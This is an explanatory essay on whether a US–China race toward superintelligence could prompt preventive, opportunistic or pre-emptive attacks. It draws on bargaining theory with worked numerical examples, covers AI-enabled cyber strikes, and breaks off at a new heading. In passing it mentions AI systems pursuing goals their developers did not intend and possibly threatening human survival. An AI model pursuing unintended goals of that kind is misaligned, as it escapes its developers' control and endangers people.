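# Could a race to advanced AI lead to war? First-strike incentives, nuclear deterrence and the chip supply chain

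## What does a first-strike incentive mean in an AI race?

A first-strike incentive is a reason for a state to attack now instead of waiting to see what its rival does. The phrase comes from nuclear strategy. During the Cold War, planners feared that a country able to destroy its enemy's missiles on the ground might be tempted to do so, and that the enemy, knowing this, would want to fire first. Scholars and officials now ask whether artificial intelligence could create a similar temptation. They worry that the United States or China will come to believe that whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability can dictate to everyone else. Either country might then use force, to stop the other from building such AI or to take advantage of having built it.

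### What the winner is supposed to win

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, but definitions differ on how capable those humans are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) measures AGI against the most competent people. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a critic of the race idea, measures it against the average person. A government that uses the lower standard will conclude sooner that its rival has AGI.

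Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. In the usual account, AGI would turn into superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers help build better systems, which in turn help build even better ones. A very fast version of this is called an intelligence explosion. Much of the fear of war depends on how fast the process would run. A country a few months behind could copy, buy or steal its way back if the process took decades, but it might never catch up if the process took months.

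A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to get its way against all others and keep that position. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, this idea spread through US policy circles after ChatGPT's release, together with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and that it would arrive suddenly. The suddenness matters because a slow arrival would give rivals time to catch up, making lasting dominance much less plausible.

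Many specialists don't believe that leading in AI would give a country a decisive advantage. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that no single threshold in AI development makes its owner all-powerful, and that competitors can replicate whatever the leader builds. America's nuclear monopoly, for example, lasted only four years. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) asked Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace about this. Sheehan says US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that a superintelligent China could wreck American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan doubts it, and reports that nuclear security specialists find the idea very hard to accept.

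Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance. The state would still need to apply it to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes that would prove unworkable. This argument bears less on the risk of war than on whether the advantage is real, since a government that wrongly believes it has a decisive advantage has the same reason to attack as one that believes so correctly.

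### What stands in the way

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so each can use deterrence against the other, which means preventing an attack by threatening to respond with more damage than the attacker would accept. This threat works only if enough nuclear weapons would survive an attack to carry it out. States therefore seek second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. For example, they hide missiles in submarines or move them around on trucks. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after the other has struck first. Under MAD, a disarming first strike, meaning an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them, is pointless because too many weapons would survive.

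Advanced AI might directly undermine mutual assured destruction (MAD) by helping its owner find a rival's nuclear-armed submarines or shoot down the rival's missiles. The prospect of this might also push the rival to act early, while its deterrent still works.

### Three different reasons to attack

The state that is behind may attack to stop the leader. In a preventive attack like this, a state strikes now because it expects to be in a worse position later. For example, China might become convinced that an American company is a year away from superintelligence and sabotage the data centre where the company is training its models. This could happen even if the United States had no hostile plan and superintelligence were impossible, because China would be acting on its fear with weapons it already has.

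The leader may attack opportunistically, while its advantage lasts. For example, the United States might acquire AI that can blind China's missile forces, expect China to match it within two years, and use that time to force Beijing to shut down its AI programme. The leader needs an advantage that works, or at least one it trusts enough to act on. Opportunistic and preventive attacks overlap, because a leader whose lead is shrinking also expects to be worse off later, and many historians would call its attack preventive too. The difference is in purpose, as the state that is behind wants to prevent a rival's superiority, while the leader wants to use its own before it fades.

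Finally, either side may launch a pre-emptive attack, which means attacking because it believes the other is about to. For example, Chinese commanders in a crisis might read a wave of American cyber intrusions as the start of an assault and fire on US bases first. This belief is about the next few hours or days, and it can reinforce itself, because whatever one side does to avoid being caught unprepared looks to the other like preparation for an attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the fear had no basis.

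People often confuse pre-emptive and preventive action, partly because "pre-emptive" in everyday English covers almost anything done early. A commentary from CNAS (2025), for instance, uses the phrase "military preemption" for a policy of making sure that nobody can build AGI. Strategists would normally call that policy preventive, because no attack is imminent in that scenario. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A believable promise not to attack this week will calm a government that fears an attack this week, but not one that fears what its rival will be able to do in five years.

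### From espionage to nuclear weapons

The mildest thing a worried state could do is steal. Its spies might copy a rival's algorithms or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Espionage belongs in the range because it is an alternative to a military attack. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any AI lead short-lived, and a state that can steal a rival's AI has less reason to bomb it. CNAS's report recommends that Washington prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China develops it first.

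Cyber sabotage goes further. An intruder could corrupt the data or code of a training run, or interfere with the power and cooling that a data centre needs. Covert physical sabotage aims at similar results. An agent might damage a transformer, for example, or tamper with equipment on its way to the site. The attacker could plausibly deny either kind of sabotage, and the victim may take some time to realise that it has been attacked. But neither would necessarily achieve much, and Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme.

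A further step would be an open strike with conventional weapons such as missiles, drones or aircraft. The obvious targets are data centres, which hold the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI. Iran has already bombed such facilities, hitting Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. An attacker could also target chip factories, but the effect would be slower, because the rival's existing data centres would keep running and it would lose only the chips it hoped to install later. Attacking a factory might also mean attacking a third country, since a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan.

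Nuclear use is the most extreme possibility. A state might choose it deliberately if it thought AI had made a disarming strike possible. It could also result from escalation, if a smaller attack led to a series of increasingly severe retaliations.

In nuclear strategy, a "first strike" normally means an attack meant to disarm an enemy by hitting its nuclear forces. In an AI race, the target might be a data center and the weapon might be malware, so the phrase should not be read as nuclear by default. Readers who assume a nuclear attack will probably find the subject far-fetched, with some reason. Rendall and colleagues themselves find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to keep a nuclear-armed rival from an activity that looks harmless. That doubt applies much less to an attack with a computer worm that nobody admits to having written.

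### Who is racing

A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, but only companies in the United States and China are now training the strongest models, and the Chinese companies are some months behind. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes China as America's only real competition in AI. The two countries are also nuclear-armed rivals who might fight over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI. Nearly all the writing on AI and first strikes is therefore about them.

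In the United States, talk of an AI race is quite open. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to VandeHei, the thinking in Washington is that the first nation to reach true superintelligence wins everything.

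It is much less clear whether China is running the same race, because its top officials mostly talk about other goals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) explains that they want to exploit AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) similarly argues that Beijing puts long-term development first, while Silicon Valley is chasing superintelligence. The government's targets fit this reading. VandeHei reports a goal of integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, which has no US equivalent.

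Some of Beijing's conduct also suggests that it doesn't expect the next year or two to settle the fate of the world. After Washington relaxed its export controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to favour its own chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government that believed the stakes were so immediate would probably have taken the chips, though it might have judged dependence on an American supplier the greater danger. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that went with the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

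Evidence on the other side has been growing. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, AGI had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention in 2023. The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term can also mean "general artificial intelligence", without the connotations that AGI has in English.

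China's AI companies are less cautious than its planners. In a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that AGI is also the stated goal of Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, and that other firms talk to investors about recursive self-improvement. Chorzempa acknowledges that he is an outlier in taking this so seriously.

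Some of the disagreement may come from looking for the wrong kind of AGI. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, documents Chinese support for robots and other AI with a physical body, partly as a route to AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly through contact with the physical world, whereas Americans picture a sudden explosion in software. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that each country imagines the kind of AGI its own strengths would produce, and that neither is well placed to recognise what the other is building. This could increase the risk of a war of miscalculation.

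CNAS's August 2026 report probably gives the most balanced assessment. In it, Stokes finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. Later events suggest that this shift has continued. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) notes that some read this as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and thinks Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

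Even if China is not racing, it could still be drawn into a war over AI. It might decide late, and in alarm, that it could not accept an American superintelligence. American officials might also act because they believed China was about to win. Stokes has already urged Washington to think through military strikes on Chinese data centres, a proposal Wilkins (2026) reported with some alarm in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*.

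### What would have to go wrong

For AI to cause such a war, a government would have to believe that someone had gained a decisive advantage or was about to. Rendall and colleagues expect that policymakers without concrete evidence will tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely. Clear signs of an intelligence explosion in a rival's laboratories could quickly change their minds, but such signs may not appear, since AGI might arrive gradually and out of sight. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

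The government would also have to expect its attack to work. If the rival kept copies of its models elsewhere, or had enough spare compute to start again, a strike might delay it by only a few months. This condition is harder for an opportunistic leader to meet, because its AI would have to produce a real military result against an enemy trying to survive.

Deterrence would also have to fail. The attacker might think that it could hide its role, or that the victim would not dare to retaliate. It might expect to be attacked whatever it did, as in the pre-emptive case. Or it might understand the danger and go ahead because losing the race looked worse. Rendall and colleagues compare this last possibility to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

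These conditions are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the risk of a first strike. A government that expects to lose permanently may attack despite poor odds of success, and accept a risk of retaliation that it would never accept in an ordinary dispute.

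## Why might rational states fight over an advantage that does not yet exist?

Political scientists who study the causes of war have found conditions under which it can be rational, at least given its beliefs, for a government to go to war over a technology that nobody has built yet.

### Why war is a puzzle

War kills people, costs money and damages whatever the two sides are fighting over. If both governments could foresee the outcome, they would do better to agree to it without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines what prevents such agreements.

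Suppose two sides are dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. More generally, if state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides cA and cB as shares of the stake, both prefer peace as long as A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It exists even when one side is much stronger, because its width is the combined cost of the war. An explanation of why a state went to war therefore has to show why it couldn't gain more by negotiating, not just that it expected to gain by fighting.

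One possible reason is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and may misrepresent it to get better terms. In 1904, for example, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it couldn't use this knowledge in negotiations. Russia would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it. A country with a secret AI breakthrough might have the same difficulty, since a demonstration that convinced its rival could also help the rival copy the system or prepare a defence.

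The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. No court or police force can make a powerful state keep its word. Suppose the United States is about to pull far ahead of China and, to avoid an attack in the meantime, promises to treat China generously later. Both governments know that the United States will have little reason to honour this promise once it is strong enough to demand better terms. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, so China could have a reason to attack even if it didn't expect an American invasion.

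Two countries can't both dominate the world, so the prize in an AI race may be impossible to divide. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could cause a war in principle, but thinks that states can usually find something else to trade. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even if only one side can have the prize, the two could draw lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them and none of the destruction. The obstacle is that the loser could refuse to accept the result, which is another commitment problem.

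### How large and fast must the shift be?

A state that is growing stronger can often make concessions that keep a worried rival from attacking. Powell models when such concessions fail. In the model, two states share a flow of benefits worth 1 in each period. Either can use force to secure an expected share of all future benefits, but fighting destroys some of their value.

To prevent an attack now, the rising state has to offer its rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting, which Powell calls M₂. It can immediately hand over the whole of the current period's benefit, 1. It can also promise future benefits, but only those left over after it has taken as much as it could win by force in the next period, M₁. Nobody would believe a promise to accept less than that. The declining state therefore prefers war if

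M₂ > 1 + δ(B − M₁)

Here B is the total value of the benefits in all periods, and δ is the discount factor, meaning how much a benefit in the next period is worth compared with the same benefit now.

War breaks out when power shifts by more in a single period than the two states together would lose by fighting, so the speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If AI made the United States stronger over twenty years, it could compensate China a little at a time, and China would always gain more from the next concession than from a war. If the same change took six months, the United States couldn't concede enough before the shift was complete.

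Powell also describes a route to war that doesn't need a sudden shift. A state might fight because keeping up its defences forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. An endless and expensive AI arms race could in principle create this incentive, although the destruction from a nuclear war would make fighting much less attractive.

### A worked example

Suppose China is the declining state and expects the United States to have superintelligence next year. The two countries dispute a stake worth 1 a year, and a benefit next year is worth 0.9 of the same benefit today. The total value of the stake over all years is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

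If China fights now, it expects to win half the stake, worth 5, and to lose c in the fighting. If it waits, it gets at most 1, because the United States can concede everything this year but will take the whole stake from next year onwards. China does better by fighting if 5 − c > 1, which means c is below 4.

A war between nuclear powers could bring far greater losses than that. Let c be 1 for the ordinary losses of war, plus a nuclear loss of 100 with probability q. War now is better than waiting only if 5 − 1 − 100q > 1, so q must be below 3%. An open attack on a nuclear power could easily carry a higher risk than that, so on these numbers China should probably wait.

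Now suppose China also sees a 20% chance that waiting will end in its subjugation, a loss of 50. The expected loss is 10, or 9 after discounting, because it would come next year. If a war now would avert this, waiting is worth 1 − 9 = −8, and China prefers war as long as 4 − 100q > −8. The limit on q rises from 3% to 12%, so China would accept four times as much nuclear risk because of an outcome it thinks probably won't happen.

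| Number in the example | What it stands for in an AI race |
|---|---|
| Stake of 1 a year | The influence, territory and trade that the two countries dispute |
| Discount of 0.9 | How much a government cares about next year compared with this year |
| Half the stake | What China expects to secure by stopping the American AI programme now |
| Nothing after this year | The belief that superintelligence would let the United States take the whole stake |
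| Ordinary cost of 1 | Conventional losses and damage to the economy |
| Nuclear loss of 100 | Devastation worth ten times the whole stake |
| q | The chance that the attack leads to nuclear war |
| 20% chance of losing 50 | The fear of losing national independence as well as the stake |

These numbers are invented, and the results depend heavily on them. If the loss from nuclear war were set at 1,000 instead of 100, the limits would be 0.3% and 1.2%. The example also assumes that each country decides like a single rational person, that both know when the shift will come, and that a war would permanently prevent it. The same arithmetic makes sabotage look much better than open war. China might lose almost nothing by launching a cyberattack and run very little risk of nuclear retaliation, so it could find the attack worthwhile even with only a modest chance of success.

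### When the shift is uncertain or hidden

No government knows whether or when its rival will get superintelligence. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models a similar situation, in which a state without a new weapon has some chance of acquiring it in each period. In the model, war becomes more likely if the resulting shift in power would be large, probable and lasting.

Suppose a state would win a war with 90% probability while it alone has the weapon, but with only 50% probability once its rival has it too. Each side would lose a tenth of the stake for every year of war. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula predicts war only if the rival's chance of getting the weapon in the coming year is above about 11%. If the chance is lower, the rival can keep the peace by making concessions, even though the shift in power would be large.

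Uncertainty about when a rival will succeed also gives a state a reason to wait. War brings heavy losses, so the state may put it off until the rival is close to success, at the risk of acting too late. Bas and Coe think this may help explain why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. American intelligence expected a Soviet atomic bomb by 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952, but the Soviets tested theirs in 1949. Bas and Coe acknowledge that the evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that Washington thought the losses from a war would be too great.

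In the model, war can also break out while neither side has the weapon, which is the current situation in the AI race. The danger is greatest when both sides expect the technology to favour one of them. It is also greater if they expect a war once somebody has the weapon, because they then have less to gain from keeping the peace now. If both countries have a similar chance of getting the weapon first, each one's hope of gaining the advantage roughly offsets its fear of the other gaining it, so neither has much reason to attack.

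Ignorance about the technology itself should make states less likely to fight over it. Bas and Coe argue that states that haven't seen what a new weapon can do will usually expect it to make only a modest difference, because most new weapons do. Israel and Egypt in the 1960s, by contrast, had seen what nuclear weapons did for other countries. Nobody has seen superintelligence, so governments might well treat it as one more new technology. But they have heard many claims that it will be decisive, and it is hard to know how much they believe them.

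Economic growth can shift power without anyone intending it to, but Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts happen because a state chooses to invest in its military. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters the state from making it, and there is no war. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to build a weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is finished. Its rival knows this and may therefore attack without conclusive evidence that a weapon exists.

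This seems to conflict with Bas and Coe, who find that secrecy can delay or prevent a war. But in their model, everybody knows that the programme exists and the state hides only its progress, so the other side never sees a clear last chance to attack. AI today looks more like this, as both governments know which companies are building the strongest models but don't always know how close those companies are to a breakthrough. If either government moved its best researchers into a secret military project, Debs and Monteiro's model would fit better, and the other side would have reason to suspect that any unexplained data centre was part of such a project.

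### Applying the theory to superintelligence

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney argues that both of Fearon's problems would be serious in a race to superintelligence. Satellites can show how many data centres a country has, but not which algorithms are running in them. This will become a bigger problem if developers keep their best models to themselves for longer, though well-placed spies could supply much of the missing information.

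The commitment problem worries Delaney more. States sometimes keep their promises because other countries would punish them for cheating, for example by cutting off trade. By definition, a state with a decisive strategic advantage wouldn't have to fear such punishment, so other states would have little reason to trust any promise it made beforehand. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more than 50% likely to gain such an advantage. Its rivals might therefore have a selfish case for a preventive war. If they trusted the country to share the benefits, they would much rather accept its superintelligence than risk a nuclear war.

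A reader who had looked into the same question put the probability below 10%, because weapons that reliably defeated a nuclear power would be extremely hard to develop. In the worked example, if a decisive advantage always led to subjugation and the other numbers stayed the same, a 50% chance of such an advantage would raise the acceptable risk of nuclear war to 25.5%, while a 10% chance would put it at 7.5%. Such a sceptical reader would presumably also doubt that China would lose the whole stake, which would lower the second figure further.

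Delaney suggests that more openness about AI capabilities would probably reduce the danger, but admits that it could backfire if a country learned something alarming. Openness helps only if countries have misunderstood each other. In 1939, for example, Powell says Britain went to war after becoming more confident that Hitler wanted things it would never concede, not because it was confused about his aims.

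*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, models the race between the US and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by acting selfishly, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In Root's version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium, the pair of choices from which neither country can gain by changing its own choice alone, is mutual sabotage.

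Suppose, with made-up payoffs, that each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 0. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging China and 3 by holding back too. If China sabotages the United States, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging China and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by sabotaging in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

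Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising new weapons that might come from an AGI breakthrough, and finds that they make the competition worse. This makes sense, since they raise the payoff for getting ahead and lower the payoff for falling behind. More surprisingly, playing the game repeatedly also makes the competition worse. Repetition often helps players cooperate, because a player who cheats can expect to be punished in a later round. Fearon's example of two gunslingers suggests why it might not help here. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, which would leave the victim unable to retaliate in a later round.

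The possibility of a pre-emptive strike adds to the instability in Root's models. In the $100 example, if whoever attacks first has an 80% chance of winning, attacking first is worth $60 after the $20 cost of war. No division of $100 gives both sides $60, so at least one will always be tempted to attack. An even split would still be better for both than the average war, but neither could trust the other to stick to it. Fearon doubts that real leaders often face anything this extreme, and finds that European leaders didn't reason this way even in July 1914. A smaller first-strike advantage would still narrow the range of workable bargains and make other disputes harder to settle. It could also make both sides more afraid of a surprise attack.

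The last of Root's models adds risks that build up for both countries as the race continues, such as misuse of AI, its spread to others, or AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. If these risks are large enough, it may be in both countries' interest to cooperate on stopping the technology from spreading.

States that fear losing a race can also speed up their own development. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND study, models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and rushing by taking fewer precautions. Exactly one of them gets AGI first, but the other still gains something by adopting it later. If the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risks of rushing, the countries are more likely to rush. If the risks are greater, they may rush anyway,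 but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

Neither country can attack the other in this model, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a war is. But it does show that the worked example, in which China could only fight or wait, was incomplete. If China thought it had a reasonable chance of catching up, or of doing quite well in second place, peace would be worth more than 1 and the case for war would be weaker.

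### How well do the assumptions hold?

The theory treats each state as one rational decision-maker. Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he considers such cases very important in practice. Powell describes how domestic politics can also cause a war when factions within a country can't commit to sharing power or wealth. Either could matter in an AI race, where the companies and officials who would gain most from winning are not the people who would suffer most in a war.

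Real governments can't calculate as precisely as the example requires, either. The choice between waiting and attacking depended on whether the risk of nuclear war was above or below 3%, or 12% with the fear of subjugation. No intelligence agency can estimate such a risk to within a few percentage points, so two equally sensible governments could make opposite decisions from the same evidence. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues more generally that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

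A bigger difficulty is that fighting is rational only if it would solve the problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard theory doesn't explain how fighting would make the rising state's promises more believable. This question doesn't arise in the simplest models because the winner takes everything forever. But a war between the United States and China would probably leave both countries in existence, along with their scientists and most of what they know about AI.

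If the attack had only an even chance of success, and failure left China facing the same future as waiting, the highest acceptable risk of nuclear war would fall from 12% to 5.5%. Now suppose the attack is certain to work but delays American superintelligence by only one year, during which China keeps the entire stake. China gains 0.9 from the extra year and another 0.9 from postponing the danger of subjugation. After subtracting the ordinary cost of 1, it is 0.8 better off, so it should attack only if the risk of nuclear war is below 0.8%. China could attack again a year later, but Bas and Coe note that repeating limited attacks adds to their cost. A government that expects only a short delay therefore has little reason to start a war, even if it is very frightened of losing the race.

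Finally, the shift in power has to be real, or at least believable. In a 2025 chapter for Perry World House and RAND, Fearon, who set out the theory thirty years earlier, doubts that AGI would produce a sudden military leap over a nuclear-armed state. In his view, nuclear weapons turned great-power conflict from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, where the two sides bid by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A country far behind in AI can still bid high if it cares enough about the stakes.

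If he is right, China would still have something after this year. Suppose its nuclear weapons let it keep a third of the stake in every later year, and that it doesn't fear subjugation. Waiting is then worth 1 + 9 × ⅓ = 4. War is worth the same when there is no risk of nuclear retaliation, so even a tiny risk would make China wait.

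## Could a lead in AI become a decisive military advantage?

The argument for a preventive war assumes that a lead in AI would quickly become a lead in power. But people would first have to turn an AI model's abilities into a force that wins battles, and their rival would be preparing in the meantime.

The best-known claim that a lead in AI could quickly become a decisive military advantage comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected automated researchers to improve AI first and then do decades of military research in a few years. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence might then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when the ground campaign lasted 100 hours. But the coalition had spent years building its weapons and practising with them, and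 then more than five months moving its forces to the Gulf.

### From a model to a fielded force

A new weapon normally goes through five stages. Engineers design it, then test it and fix what fails. Manufacturers build or convert factories and find suppliers. Soldiers learn to operate and repair it. Finally, commanders develop a doctrine, an agreed way of using the weapon alongside their other forces. The F-35 fighter took almost 14 years to go from its main contract in 2001 to its first combat-ready squadron in 2015. Countries can move much faster in an emergency. The United States dropped the first atomic bomb three years after it set up the Manhattan Project.

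AI should help most with design, which is mainly thinking. It could test thousands of designs in simulation, write the control software, plan the production line and tutor the crews. It might also speed up the contracts and reviews that slow peacetime programmes.

More intelligence would do little to shorten other delays. Engineers have to fire real missiles to find out whether they work, and factories have to wait for machine tools. A simulation is only as accurate as its data, and nobody has data on how an untried weapon will perform against an enemy who is adapting to it. Robots could eventually take over much of the physical work, but someone would have to design, test and manufacture them first.

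### A sudden new weapon

Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly give whoever has it first a decisive "wonder weapon". The testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, draws on a RAND paper that Mitre wrote with Joel Predd. Mitre also asked what the US government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

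A weapon like this would arrive soonest if it needed no new hardware. Better guidance software for drones an army already owns, for example, could skip the factory stage. A new kind of aircraft or missile would go through all five stages, and a rival who saw the tests could start developing a countermeasure, which might be much cheaper than the weapon.

Quantity matters too. When the United States dropped its second atomic bomb on Japan, it did not have a third ready. Two bombs were enough against a country that was already losing, but they would not have let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

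Mitre doesn't expect a laboratory to produce a wonder weapon on its own, and thinks the government should be looking for possible ways to develop one now. It would do this by giving military operators AI on suitable networks, with enough compute, and letting them experiment. This would take time, but a country that had already done it could move faster when a much better model arrived.

### A disabling cyberattack

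Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's computer systems that it enables a "splendid first cyber strike", which leaves the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack. This is the most direct way to turn a model into a weapon, because the weapon is also software and needs no factory.

The attacker still has to get into military networks, many of which are not connected to the internet, and stay hidden there until the attack. It has to rehearse on a copy of the enemy's systems, even though it will know only part of how those systems work. It also needs ordinary forces in position, because the victim will start repairing the damage at once. In February 2022, for example, Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine about an hour before it invaded, but Ukrainian forces found other ways to communicate and kept fighting.

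AI could shorten nearly all of this work except positioning forces. A million AI programmers working around the clock could search every piece of software a rival's armed forces use, and perhaps write an attack for each flaw. But the rival could use its own AI to find and repair flaws, and a model six months behind the attacker's would probably find many of the same flaws. The attacker also can't fully test an attack on the real target without revealing it.

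Mitre describes an attack that prevents retaliation in cyberspace. Even if it succeeded completely, the victim would still have its missiles, ships and aircraft, though perhaps not the means to coordinate them. A few days of confusion could decide a battle over an island, but would not give the attacker lasting control over a large country unless it could exploit the confusion with other forces.

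### Better planning and autonomous forces

AI might also improve a whole military a little at a time. Mitre calls this a systemic shift and gives three examples of balances that AGI could upset. One is between hiding and finding, since AI could search satellite images for missile launchers but could also design better decoys. Another is between precision and mass, because cheap autonomous drones might overwhelm a few expensive weapons. The third is between centralised and decentralised command. AI might let a headquarters direct every unit, or let each unit fight on its own when communications fail. It isn't clear which side of each balance AI would favour, so even the country with the best AI can't be sure it would benefit.

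Militaries could start using planning software quite soon because it works with forces they already have. Officers would still have to connect it to their sensors and supply records, learn when to trust it, and practise acting on its advice. Autonomous forces take longer because they have to be manufactured.

Mitre, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, argues that using a technology well has tended to matter more than having it first. Britain, for example, introduced tanks in 1916, and in 1940 France and Britain together had more of them than Germany did. Germany still defeated France that year, largely because it had learned to use tanks in concentrated formations with radios and air support.

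Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly argues that AGI could bring strategic surprise only if armed forces integrated its applications into their capabilities. It also predicts that AGI would affect international security mostly through information. That prediction may be too narrow if AI can also run drones and factories, but the essay is right about the need for integration.

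The country with the best AI models may not be the fastest to put them to military use. RAND (2026) treats the race to develop AGI and the race to gain military power from AI as separate contests. China installs more industrial robots than any other country (Rogelberg, 2026), which could help it mass-produce drones. RAND also warns that accidents and misuse could offset some of AI's benefits. An army that skipped testing to save time might have such accidents in battle.

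### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might not need a new weapon to gain a decisive advantage if its economy became much larger than all the others combined. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, explores this route to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "complete world domination". The leading country would not have to attack anyone or break international norms. Davidson considers whether it could end up with more than 99% of world output, and calls the piece speculative.

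The argument depends on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio between two economies growing at the same rate stays constant. If both double every year and one starts a year earlier, the one that started first will always be twice as large.

Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5. When the second country starts, the first is again twice as large. Ten and a half months later, the first country has doubled three more times and is 16 times its original size, while the second has not quite finished its first doubling. The leader is now more than eight times as large, although its head start is still one year. No real economy could grow this way for long, but a short period of it might be enough for a decisive military advantage.

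AI could produce growth like this if AI workers and robots built more chips, power stations and robots, then used them to build still more. Davidson also examines trade and the spread of technology, which would probably help other countries keep up, and resources in space, which could let the leader keep growing after it ran short of land and energy on Earth.

A country still has to turn its wealth into military power, which it can do quickly if it already has the factories. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, but two oceans kept its enemies from bombing the factories. If a country's economy were doubling every few months, other countries would be able to see it, and Forethought deliberately leaves out whether they would use force to stop that growth. By Powell's reasoning, the danger of war would come late, once the leader was growing too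 fast to buy its rivals off.

### How far ahead is the United States?

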